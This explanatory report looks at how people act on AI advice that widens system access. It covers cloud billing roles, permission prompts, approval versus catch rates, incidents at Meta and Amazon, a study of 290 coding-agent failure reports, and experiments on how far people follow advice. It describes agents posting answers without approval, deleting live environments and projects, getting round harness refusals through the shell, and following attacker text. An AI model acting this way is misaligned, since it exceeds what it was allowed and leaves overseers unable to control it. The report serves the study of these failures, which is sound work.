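# When humans act on AI advice that expands system permissions

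## What counts as AI advice that expands permissions, and how uptake is measured

Permission-expanding advice is a recommendation or request from an AI system that, if accepted, gives a person, a program or the AI system itself more access, or weakens a security setting. Typical cases are a broader role in a company's cloud account, an open network port, a weaker login rule, or a command that runs with all of the user's rights. The operator is whoever has the authority to accept or refuse the change, such as a professional administrator, a software developer or a person at home adjusting a phone.

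Suppose a company rents servers and storage from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Someone in the finance department needs to see what the company spends there, so an administrator asks an AI chatbot how to arrange it. The chatbot recommends a role named Owner. The administrator assigns it, the colleague can now see the spending, and nobody has any reason to revisit the decision.

A permission is one form of access, such as the right to read a file rather than change it. Administrators seldom grant permissions one at a time. Google Cloud's *Access control for Cloud Billing APIs* explains that permissions are bundled into roles, which administrators assign to users. On Google's service, the viewer role for a billing account lets a user see costs, prices and transactions. The administrator role also lets a user close the account, change the payment details and decide who else has access.

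Azure works similarly. Microsoft's *Manage access to billing information for Azure* lists four roles that open the billing pages: Owner, Contributor, Reader and Billing Reader. Any of them would have let the colleague see the figures, but they differ widely in what else they allow. According to Microsoft's overview of Azure roles, an Owner can manage all resources and assign roles to other people, a Contributor can manage resources but can't assign roles, and a Reader can only view resources. Billing Reader is narrower still, giving access to billing information but no power to create or manage services.

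Under the principle of least privilege, the chatbot should have recommended Billing Reader. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar definition in its current glossary entry, *least privilege*. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle was to limit damage. A finance clerk who can only read bills can't delete a database by accident, and neither can a thief with the clerk's password. They also noted that when someone misuses a privilege, there are fewer suspects to investigate if fewer hold it.

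Advice can expand permissions and still be right. Even Billing Reader gives the colleague new access. Advice is excessive when it recommends more access than the task requires, and the practical question is whether operators can tell a sound expansion from an excessive one.

Google Cloud's *Find the right predefined roles* says that there are hundreds of predefined roles and that finding one that satisfies least privilege can be hard. Google therefore offers a tool in which the administrator describes a task and Gemini, its AI model, suggests roles. According to *Get predefined role suggestions with Gemini assistance*, Gemini often suggests a service's general Admin, Editor or Viewer role by default. To get the narrowest role, the administrator has to include a phrase such as "least permissive" or "minimum permissions" in the request. Asking for "limited access to manage my secrets" still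 leads to the general roles. The breadth of the advice therefore depends partly on how the request is worded, and an administrator who has never heard of least privilege is unlikely to use the necessary phrases.

### Three forms of the decision

The billing example shows the simplest form, in which the operator carries out the advice by hand. After reading the chatbot's answer, the administrator opens the Azure portal, finds the page for role assignments and makes the change, or pastes a command into a terminal. Those steps take some effort and give the administrator a chance to notice the other roles on the list. They also make it harder for researchers to measure uptake, because the cloud service's logs can show that an administrator assigned a role but normally don't link the change to the chatbot conversation behind it.

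In other cases, software prepares the change and the operator only has to accept it. Google's role tool does this for some suggestions and leaves others to be carried out by hand. If Gemini suggests a role for a single project, the administrator clicks to add it and saves, and the colleague then has the role. If the suggestion is for a whole organisation, a folder or a specific resource, the button is inactive, and the administrator has to copy the role's name and grant it manually. Google Cloud recommends checking any suggested role against its reference list of roles before granting it, but the tool doesn't require this.

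Microsoft offers a more ambitious version, the Conditional Access optimization agent. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks. Conditional Access policies set the rules for signing in, such as requiring users to confirm a login on a second device. Every 24 hours the agent scans an organisation's policies, users and applications and proposes changes. It changes existing policies only after an administrator approves a proposal, which takes one click. New policies start in a report-only mode, in which the service records what a policy would have done without enforcing it. Most of the proposals tighten security, so they illustrate how administrators decide on AI proposals but are not advice that expands permissions. But the agent also flags policies that have no exceptions and could lock people out, and an administrator who adds an exception in response loosens the policy.

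A permission prompt is different again because it interrupts an agent in the middle of a task. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows a typical one. The agent is about to run `npm test`, which the prompt describes as running the test suite. The developer can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about such commands, or refuse. Some prompts also let the developer switch to an automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in the developer's place. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls prompts of this kind runtime permission requests.

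Strictly speaking, a permission prompt is a request rather than a recommendation. The chatbot in the billing example gave an opinion about what access a colleague should have, while the coding agent asks for something it needs for its own next step, so the operator has a different decision to make. Salerno and colleagues argue that permission systems should separate what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended, and a developer facing a prompt has to consider both. A command may be harmless in itself but unrelated to the job. Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user's task called for.

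The effect of approval also differs. Assigning the Owner role changes a stored setting until somebody reverses it, whereas approving `npm test` once lets the command run, but the approval itself changes no setting. A command approved once could still delete files, send data elsewhere or assign somebody the Owner role.

Each of these is a moment when a person decides. A standing permission is a rule or role, set in advance, that lets later actions go ahead without a new decision, such as the colleague's Owner role. A developer who chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a command also creates one, because Claude Code saves a rule to a settings file and applies it to future sessions in the same code repository. Approval to modify files lasts only until the session ends. In Anthropic's documentation, allow rules let a tool run without approval, ask rules force a prompt, and deny rules block the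 tool. Deny rules take precedence over ask rules, which take precedence over allow rules.

The wording of a standing permission may not make clear how much it covers. An allow rule for `git log *` covers only commands that display a project's history, while `git *` covers every Git command. Devbox is a tool that runs other commands inside a prepared environment, so a rule for `devbox run *` covers any command that follows `run`, including one that deletes files. A developer who writes that rule by hand may have meant only to allow running tests.

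### Why an excessive grant looks like success

If the chatbot had recommended a role that was too narrow, the colleague would have been unable to open the billing page and would have complained, probably within minutes. The Owner role prompts no complaint, because the colleague gets the figures and never opens the pages where an Owner can delete servers or appoint other Owners.

Saltzer and Schroeder described the same asymmetry in the design of protection systems. A mistake in a mechanism that grants access explicitly tends to result in a refusal, which people soon detect. A mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, and this "may go unnoticed in normal use" because, they noted, normal use seldom includes attempts to use improper access. They were writing about faulty design, but their reasoning applies fairly well to faulty advice.

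The excess can also spread, because an Owner can assign roles. A list of what the colleague can open today therefore understates what the administrator granted. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that to find out whether a person could reach a file, one must check whether the person has access now, whether they can change who has access, whether they can change who may make that change, and so on.

Administrators can't easily learn from experience whether they have granted too much access. An administrator who accepts fifty broad roles from a chatbot may see fifty tasks succeed and conclude that the advice is excellent. The unneeded access is likely to go unnoticed unless someone reviews the role assignments, or it is used by accident or by someone with a stolen password. For the same reason, researchers judging an operator's decision need to know the narrowest access that would have been enough,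 as well as whether the task succeeded.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

The approval rate, the share of all requests that operators accept, is the easiest figure to collect. The maker of a coding agent can compute it from usage logs. But it is a poor measure of operators' judgement because it combines good and bad requests. Measuring judgement requires two other figures. The catch rate is the share of excessive or harmful requests that operators refuse, and the false-refusal rate is the share of sound requests that they refuse.

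Take 1,000 requests, of which 10 are excessive and 990 are sound, and three imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Excessive requests refused (of 10) | Sound requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate | Catch rate | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Reads nothing, approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses ten, mostly the wrong ones | 2 | 8 | 99% | 20% | 0.8% |

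The perfect reviewer and the poor one have identical approval rates, and the reviewer who reads nothing is one percentage point away from both. The arithmetic behind this is short. If *b* is the share of requests that are excessive, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-refusal rate, then

approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *c*).

When *b* is 1%, going from catching everything to catching nothing changes the approval rate by only one percentage point, which a slight change in *f* can hide completely.

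Counting correct decisions doesn't solve the problem. If ten of 1,000 requests are excessive, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 990 times. A reviewer who refuses two excessive requests and eight sound ones is right 984 times, counting the 982 sound requests approved. The second reviewer scores lower, despite being the only one who stopped any excessive requests. The catch rate can also mislead on its own, since a reviewer who refuses all 1,000 requests has a catch rate of 100%.

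Standing permissions further complicate the approval rate, because the operator is never asked about the actions they cover. Suppose allow rules automatically approve 800 of the 990 sound requests. The perfect reviewer now sees 200 requests and approves 190, so the approval rate falls from 99% to 95% with no change in skill or care. Comparing the approval rates of two products or user groups is therefore risky without knowing what their rules already let through.

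Approval rates are nonetheless common and catch rates rare, because catch rates are harder to measure. Someone has to decide which requests were excessive, and usage logs don't record that judgement. Excessive requests may also be few, and with only ten of them, one decision shifts the catch rate by ten percentage points. Experimenters can avoid both problems by planting excessive requests, though participants then see a larger share of them than they might at work.

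Research on AI advice in general has its own terms for these outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance, in the stricter sense, is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses the term more loosely. It divides decisions into correct adherence, detrimental adherence, corrective override and detrimental override, and counts both following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice as appropriate reliance. Under this looser definition, a reviewer who accepts everything without reading it would score 99% if 99% of the advice were correct, without showing any ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

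When the advice is about a quantity, experimenters often measure the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the adviser's. It ranges from 0, if they keep their first answer, to 1, if they adopt the adviser's.

Two common explanations for low catch rates are automation bias and habituation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system fails to flag, instead of checking other evidence. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of this bias. Habituation is the decline in attention to a repeated message. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the related term "approval fatigue" for when users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

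An administrator might accept the Owner role because the recommendation came from a system that seems to know Azure well, or because they had already clicked through dozens of dialog boxes that afternoon. The reason affects which remedy would work, since showing fewer dialog boxes might help in the second case but not the first.

Refusing good advice has drawbacks too. In the billing case, the colleague doesn't get the figures. Refusing a suggestion to require a second login step leaves accounts easier to break into, so habitually refusing advice isn't reliably the secure choice. Least privilege can also be overdone. Google Cloud warns that the narrowest role may not cover what a user needs later, in which case the user has to make another request and wait again.

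How much a refusal disrupts the work depends partly on the design of the permission prompt. In Claude Code, the agent continues the task if a developer answers no and adds a comment explaining why, but a no without a comment in the main conversation stops the agent's turn. An operator who can say "no, use the narrower role" gives up much less by refusing than one who can only approve or reject the whole request.

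Leaving aside the time spent reading, the third reviewer in the table therefore does better than the one who approves everything only if an excessive grant does, on average, more than four times as much harm as a false refusal. This is because the third reviewer prevents two excessive grants but makes eight false refusals. The condition seems very likely to hold for control of a company's whole cloud account, but this is much less clear for a command that reads one extra file.

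## Incidents at Meta and Amazon, and 290 reports from users of coding agents

In March 2026 a Meta employee followed technical advice that an AI agent had posted on an internal forum. For about two hours afterwards, other employees could open sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to see. Unlike the billing example, this case was real, and few public cases seem to fit the definition of permission-expanding advice as well.

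### An answer on Meta's internal forum

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the incident, drawing on internal Meta communications and an incident report. An employee asked a routine technical question on the forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent, which resembled an AI assistant called OpenClaw, analysed the question, then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

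The employee who had asked the question then followed the advice. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, this set off a chain of events that gave some engineers access to systems they should not have been able to use. The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and slightly longer according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale.

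Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder reported that a spokesperson also said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. The company pointed out that a human could also give bad advice. But a colleague who answers a question has normally at least read the reply before posting it. The engineer never approved this reply, so the employee who asked the question may have been the first person to judge it.

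The incident therefore had at least two points where a person could have stopped it. The agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval, which left the employee who had asked for help to judge the answer. People who need help with a technical problem often struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one. It isn't clear whether the change also needed a second person's approval.

Meta has not disclosed what the change was, so it is hard to say how careless the employee's decision was. Adding a large group to a database's list of permitted readers would have looked like a decision about access. Engadget's phrase "domino effect" suggests something less direct, perhaps a setting that affected access only through other systems. If so, the employee may not have realised that the change would affect access, and a warning to be careful with permissions would have helped little.

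Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a human who trusted its output. Companies often try to contain agents by limiting what the agents can open or change, but limits on the agent's access to data would probably not have helped at Meta, because the employee supplied the necessary access. A rule that stopped the agent from posting without approval would have helped if the engineer had then read the answer and spotted the mistake.

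### The Kiro incident at Amazon Web Services

In an incident at Amazon three months earlier, the AI tool already had excessive access when it started work. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a service called Cost Explorer that shows customers what they spend. Cost Explorer was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (Financial Times, 2026). Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, an AI coding agent that AWS makes and sells, to carry out certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which in this context usually means the resources a service runs on.

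Amazon published a rebuttal the following day. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual change. The company said that only Cost Explorer had failed, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. A spokesperson told Reuters that the region was one of two in mainland China and that the event was brief.

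The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the Financial Times described what the agent did and Amazon described the access that made it possible. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a live environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same misconfigured role could have deleted it, but that doesn't show whether a person would have chosen to.

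Two checks should have applied. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. Changes of this kind also normally need a second person's approval. But employees said that the company treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator, with the same permissions, and the engineers involved had not needed anyone else to approve their changes. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

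It is unclear what the engineer saw. Kiro may have displayed a request to delete the environment, which the engineer approved, or a vaguer request that didn't make the deletion clear. The engineer may also have let Kiro run without asking for approval. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the last possibility. If so, nobody considered the deletion and approved it before it happened.

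The incident is thus only partly a case of permission-expanding advice. Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times suggests that an AI system recommended the broad role. The role was a standing permission that gave an engineer more access than the company intended, and Kiro inherited it. The incident does show that an excessive permission can cause harm some time after it is granted, since apparently nobody noticed any trouble from the role until an agent used it.

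The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding products. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

After the December incident, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Peer review is sensible because a colleague can ask whether an engineer needs the power to delete a live service at all. That question is easier to answer in advance than during a repair, when an agent has proposed a fix and the service is still faulty. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run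 commands in production, and that such broad access shouldn't exist without peer review, "AI or not".

However, peer review works only if the second person examines the request. Amazon's statement does not include how many requests reviewers refuse, so it is unknown how often the review stops a bad one.

### Advice from an outdated wiki

Another Amazon incident resembles the one at Meta more closely, although there is no report that it changed anyone's access. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026. One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. Amazon said that none of the outages it reviewed had involved AI-written code and only one had involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from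 an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say which outage this was or what the tool had advised.

Old documentation misled engineers long before AI tools existed. But an engineer who opens a wiki page may notice that nobody has edited it for years, or that it mentions a system the company no longer uses. An AI answer based on the page may be better written, but it can repeat the mistake and omit those clues, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

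Amazon maintained that the cause "was unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error have a wider effect than it should have. On this view, the user's error was following the advice. That is a defensible way to assign responsibility within a company, but if investigators record only "user error", incident statistics won't show that the user was following an AI tool's recommendation.

In the same week, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (Financial Times, 2026) described a stricter remedy than peer review. According to the article, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president in Amazon's retail business, told staff in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), for *‘Proceed with caution’*, that these engineers did not need senior sign-off, and said in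 its own statement that reports of new approval requirements were false.

Treadwell's note may have described a plan that Amazon later dropped or narrowed, but that is a guess. According to Roytburg, internal documents obtained by CNBC also mentioned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. The report of a senior sign-off rule is disputed and concerns the retail business, so the rule is not an established response to the Kiro incident. Amazon itself announced peer review for production access at AWS.

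People working alone may have no colleague to review their work. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a new website when the agent began destroying the site's live environment, including a database with years of course data. Here too, the harm was destruction rather than wider access. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traced the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to treat the live system as safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He later admitted that he had relied too much on the agent and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and execute the changes.

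### What 290 reports say about approval

Losses like Grigorev's are common enough that researchers have collected reports of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents misused their access to files or could have. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report software faults. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US catalogue of security flaws (11). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

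Zhong and colleagues classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which somebody demonstrated an attack method, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They read 100 reports themselves to define a set of labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

They sorted the causes by whether the fault lay with the AI model, the user's review or the harness, the program that carries out the model's commands. A report could have several causes, so the figures in the table add up to far more than 290.

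| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model took a wrong action | 130 | It deleted files that the user wanted to rename |
| The model did not follow an instruction | 56 | A long session pushed the instruction out of its working memory |
| The model followed an attacker's instructions | 21 | Text in a web page led it to leak secrets |
| A guardrail in the harness failed | 147 | A filter blocked one delete command but allowed another |
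| The harness applied a rigid policy | 130 | It allowed every change inside the project folder |
| The user had switched on automatic approval | 80 | No prompt appeared before the action |
| The approval prompt was uninformative | 31 | It showed a command but not what the command would do |

User review contributed to 105 reports, or 36%. The last two rows add up to 111, so six reports must fall under both.

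In the 80 auto-approved cases, the users saw no request before the damage because they had already turned on what developers call "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), in which the agent acts without asking. Claude Code has such a mode in addition to its allow rules. Zhong and colleagues attribute the choice to approval fatigue, since users can otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. This is plausible, but the count shows only that automatic approval was on. Some users may have chosen it because they trusted the agent or wanted to leave it running overnight.

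The 31 cases of uninformative approval are closer to failures of judgement, though perhaps the user isn't to blame. Zhong and colleagues give an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks it to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file outside the project folder. Codex responds with a dense shell script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches the result. The user can choose to approve it and not be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. The user has to decipher the script to learn that it changes only one word, and the standing permission could cover many future edits unrelated to that word.

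Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine to anyone who has installed Python software, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. An operator could read the whole prompt and still not know whether to refuse, so more attention would not have raised the catch rate unless the operator had also opened the file.

Some of the reports concern requests for wider access. Several harnesses run commands in a sandbox, a restricted area isolated from the rest of the computer. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox suited the work poorly, for example because it blocked a project's tests. When a command fails for this reason, the harness may offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. The user gets this request to expand permissions just after watching the restricted version fail. According to the researchers, repeated offers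 push users to turn the sandbox off altogether.

One user of Cursor, an AI code editor, switched off its deletion protection so the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a sensible reason to allow some deletions, but switching off the protection allowed the agent to delete far more than the duplicates.

Even if an operator refuses a request, the agent may still get the access. In 77 reports, agents could get round a harness's restrictions by using the shell, the program that runs typed commands. If the harness denied a request to read a file with its built-in tool, the agent could read the same file with the command `cat`. A researcher would still count the operator's correct refusal towards the catch rate.

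### The missing denominator

None of these sources can show how often people follow bad advice about access, because incident reports are written only when something goes wrong. There would have been no Sev 1 and no news story if the Meta employee had doubted the answer and ignored it, if the advice had been sound, or if it had exposed the data without anyone noticing.

A collection of incidents can't be used to estimate the catch rate, because it contains some of the harmful requests that operators accepted and almost none of those they refused. The operators in it will look careless however careful operators are in general.

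The same gap makes it impossible to tell from the 290 reports how dangerous automatic approval is. It contributed to 80 of them, or 28%. Suppose that each report comes from one working session and that users are equally likely to report trouble whether or not they had automatic approval on. If *p* is the share of all sessions that run with automatic approval, the risk of a reported problem in those sessions, relative to the others, is

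relative risk = (80 / 210) ÷ (*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The 290 reports don't show whether automatic approval makes a report more likely, because that depends on what share of all sessions use it. If 5% do, those sessions are about seven times as likely as others to produce a report. If 28% do, the risk is the same. If 60% do, automatic approval appears to cut the risk by three-quarters, perhaps because people use it mainly for unimportant projects.

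Comparisons between products have the same problem. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and GitHub's Copilot for 28, but these counts are little evidence of how safe each one is without data on how many people use it, for what work, and how readily they post complaints in public. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Meta case, *Incident 1471* (2026), lists the alleged harm and a single news report, but likewise doesn't include how often Meta's employees followed an agent's advice safely.

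Visible damage is also more likely to be reported publicly. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately and 10% later. In the remaining 8%, the affected user never found out, and security researchers brought the cases to light. (Percentages are rounded.) Reports are therefore likely to undercount excessive access in particular, since it can go unnoticed for as long as the Owner role did in the billing example.

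Companies also have some control over what enters the record. An early version of the document for Amazon's March meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Whether the deletion corrected an error or hid something embarrassing, an outsider counting AI-related incidents would get a different total from each version.

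Meta or Amazon could fill much of the gap with its own data. The company would have to record each piece of AI advice that affected access and whether an employee applied it. An expert would then have to review a sample of cases, including those in which nothing went wrong.

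## Judge-advisor experiments: how far people move towards advice

In laboratory experiments, researchers record every piece of advice and what each participant did with it, including the ignored advice that incident reports leave out. Most of these experiments use a design called the judge-advisor system. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced it to study situations in which one person decides and others only advise. Earlier research had concentrated on groups of equals or on people deciding alone, according to *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017).

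The participant who decides is the judge. The judge answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then gives a final answer. If the answers are numbers, the experimenter can calculate how far the judge moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose an administrator estimates that 20 accounts need access to a shared folder. An adviser says 60, and the administrator settles on 32. The weight of advice is (32 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 12/40 = 0.3, so the administrator moved 30% of the way towards the adviser's figure.

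The formula is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. The weight also doesn't measure whether the decision was good, as *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment* cautions. If the right number was 20, the administrator has given 12 accounts access they don't need, and if it was 60, 28 accounts still lack access they need.

A person answering yes or no can't move part of the way towards the advice. For such decisions, Treffenstädt writes, researchers usually report the share of final answers that match the advice. That share includes people who agreed from the start. If 70 of 100 administrators already meant to grant a role, and advice to grant it persuades 6 of the other 30, then 76% of the final answers match the advice. A better measure of influence is the share of people who switched among those who first disagreed, which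 here is 20%.

*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* estimates weights for two-option choices in a different way. Participants chose between two diseases, A and S, using their own information and advice from humans and AI systems. The model is

ln(odds of choosing A) = bias + the sum, over the three kinds of source, of *β* × (number favouring A − number favouring S) × ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)).

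*β* is the weight people give to a kind of source, and a weight of 1 means they trust it exactly as much as its accuracy warrants. If an adviser is right 80% of the time and the person has no bias or other information, a weight of 1 gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the adviser's choice, a weight of 0.5 gives 2 to 1, and a weight of 2 gives 16 to 1. The method requires knowing each source's accuracy, but administrators seldom know how often a chatbot recommends the right role.

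### People usually discount advice

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, then showed them answers from other students and let them revise. In the sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and the adviser says 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the midpoint of the two guesses is less than two years off. Averaging often helps because independent errors partly cancel out, so researchers commonly treat 0.5 as the sensible weight for an adviser who knows about as much as the judge.

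The students gave the advice a mean weight of only 0.27, although their advisers were about as accurate as they were. Researchers call this tendency to underweight advice egocentric discounting. Yaniv attributes it to people knowing the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the adviser's. Even with this discounting, the advice cut the students' average error from 56 years to 45.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found in three studies that people discount advice, and measured in a fourth how much people would pay for it. They also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. According to Treffenstädt, discounting had become one of the most robust findings in the field by the time Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed it in *Advice taking and decision-making*.

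*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) gives the best estimate of how far people move towards advice. It combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way towards the advice. It also found signs of publication bias, so the true figure may be lower. The description of the adviser mattered most. People moved 32% of the way when the description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

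Giving advice little weight is useful caution only if people give bad advice less weight than good advice. In another of Yaniv's experiments, a computer generated advice that pointed towards the truth half the time and away from it the other half. When the advice was close to their own answer, the more knowledgeable participants gave helpful advice a weight of 0.33 and unhelpful advice 0.29, while the less knowledgeable gave 0.42 and 0.34. Participants could partly tell the two kinds apart, but they still moved a good part of the way towards the unhelpful advice, and overall the advice barely improved their accuracy.

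People also often rely too little on good advice. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study in which participants did so even after learning how good their advisers were. The shortfall was largest with the best advisers.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known findings about advice from machines seem to conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) described algorithm aversion, which *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises as people discounting an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans. Logg and colleagues (2019) described algorithm appreciation, in which people are more likely to follow the same advice if they think it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

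The two results are compatible, because people may favour an algorithm until they see it fail. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, review research showing that aversion to algorithms is stronger for tasks that seem subjective and weaker when people can slightly adjust the algorithm's answer. Aversion is also often stronger among experts in the subject, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025).

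Most of these conditions make people more likely to follow an AI's advice about permissions. Which role opens a billing page is a factual question, and many of the people asking it are not experts. Most importantly, operators rarely notice when the AI has recommended too much access because, as in the billing example, people complain only when they have too little.

If reputations are easier to lose than to gain, operators could stop trusting an AI system that sometimes recommends too little access but keep trusting one that routinely recommends too much. This is an inference from experiments on other tasks, but it suggests that operators could learn from experience to prefer the worse adviser.

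### Language models as advisers

In a paper revised in February 2026, Fu and Hanaki compared advice from ChatGPT with advice from people. They showed 87 students at the University of Osaka 30 Japanese news articles, some written by people, some by an older AI model and some by both. The students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, saw advice for ten seconds and answered again. Some received GPT-4's estimates and others received fellow students' estimates.

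The students gave ChatGPT's advice a mean weight of 0.59, nearly twice the 0.33 they gave their peers' advice. Yet the two sets of advice were almost equally accurate, at 72.1% for ChatGPT and 71.9% for peers, on a scale where 100% means no error.

In 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 133 other students and added advice from academic linguists. The students gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.55, ChatGPT's 0.51 and that of students from the earlier sessions 0.32. The linguists' estimates were the least accurate, averaging 69.2%, but the students didn't know this and were responding to the title of expert. The linguists weren't paid for accuracy, so their results are weak evidence of their ability.

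In other experiments, the adviser's label has less effect. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 students advice from a GPT model on multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects. Neither the adviser's label ("AI chatbot" or human "expert") nor the correctness of the advice significantly changed how much weight the students gave it.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 participants played a city manager making forecasts. The advice was scripted but labelled as coming from the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), an outside AI assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert. The table includes the experiment's results, averaged over participants.

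| Experiment | Adviser, as described to participants | Mean weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Yaniv | Other students | 0.27 |
| Fu and Hanaki, 2023–24 sessions | ChatGPT | 0.59 |
| | Other students | 0.33 |
| Fu and Hanaki, 2025 sessions | Academic linguists | 0.55 |
| | ChatGPT | 0.51 |
| | Students from earlier sessions | 0.32 |
| *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* | Human expert | 0.44 |
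| | Personal AI | 0.41 |
| | Enterprise AI | 0.38 |

The order in the last three rows depends on the calculation method. When the researchers instead fitted a single weight to all participants' answers, enterprise AI came first with 0.65, and the other two had 0.55 each. That method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the participant's first answer. The labels also came with different forecasting tasks in a fixed order, so the experiment can't show that people prefer one label to another.

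These results are consistent if people's reliance on a language model depends on the alternative. People rely on a model more than on someone like themselves, and about as much as on a human expert. An operator at work may have no expert to ask, so the alternative to the chatbot is often the operator's own guess or a colleague's, and people rely on the chatbot more than on either.

However, the American Marketing Association's meta-analysis *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a strong "human superiority effect". It separates people who only evaluate advice from those who must decide whether to follow it. The meta-analysis covers advice to consumers in many areas, some of them probably more personal than cloud roles or news articles, so it doesn't refute Fu and Hanaki's result. But it is a reason not to assume that people favour AI advice in general.

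People's stated opinions of an adviser may also differ from how they respond to its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with either a language model or a human adviser. They rated the models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but the donations of those who talked to a model did not differ from those of people who talked to a human or received no advice. A survey showing that administrators trust an AI assistant would therefore be weak evidence that they act on its recommendations.

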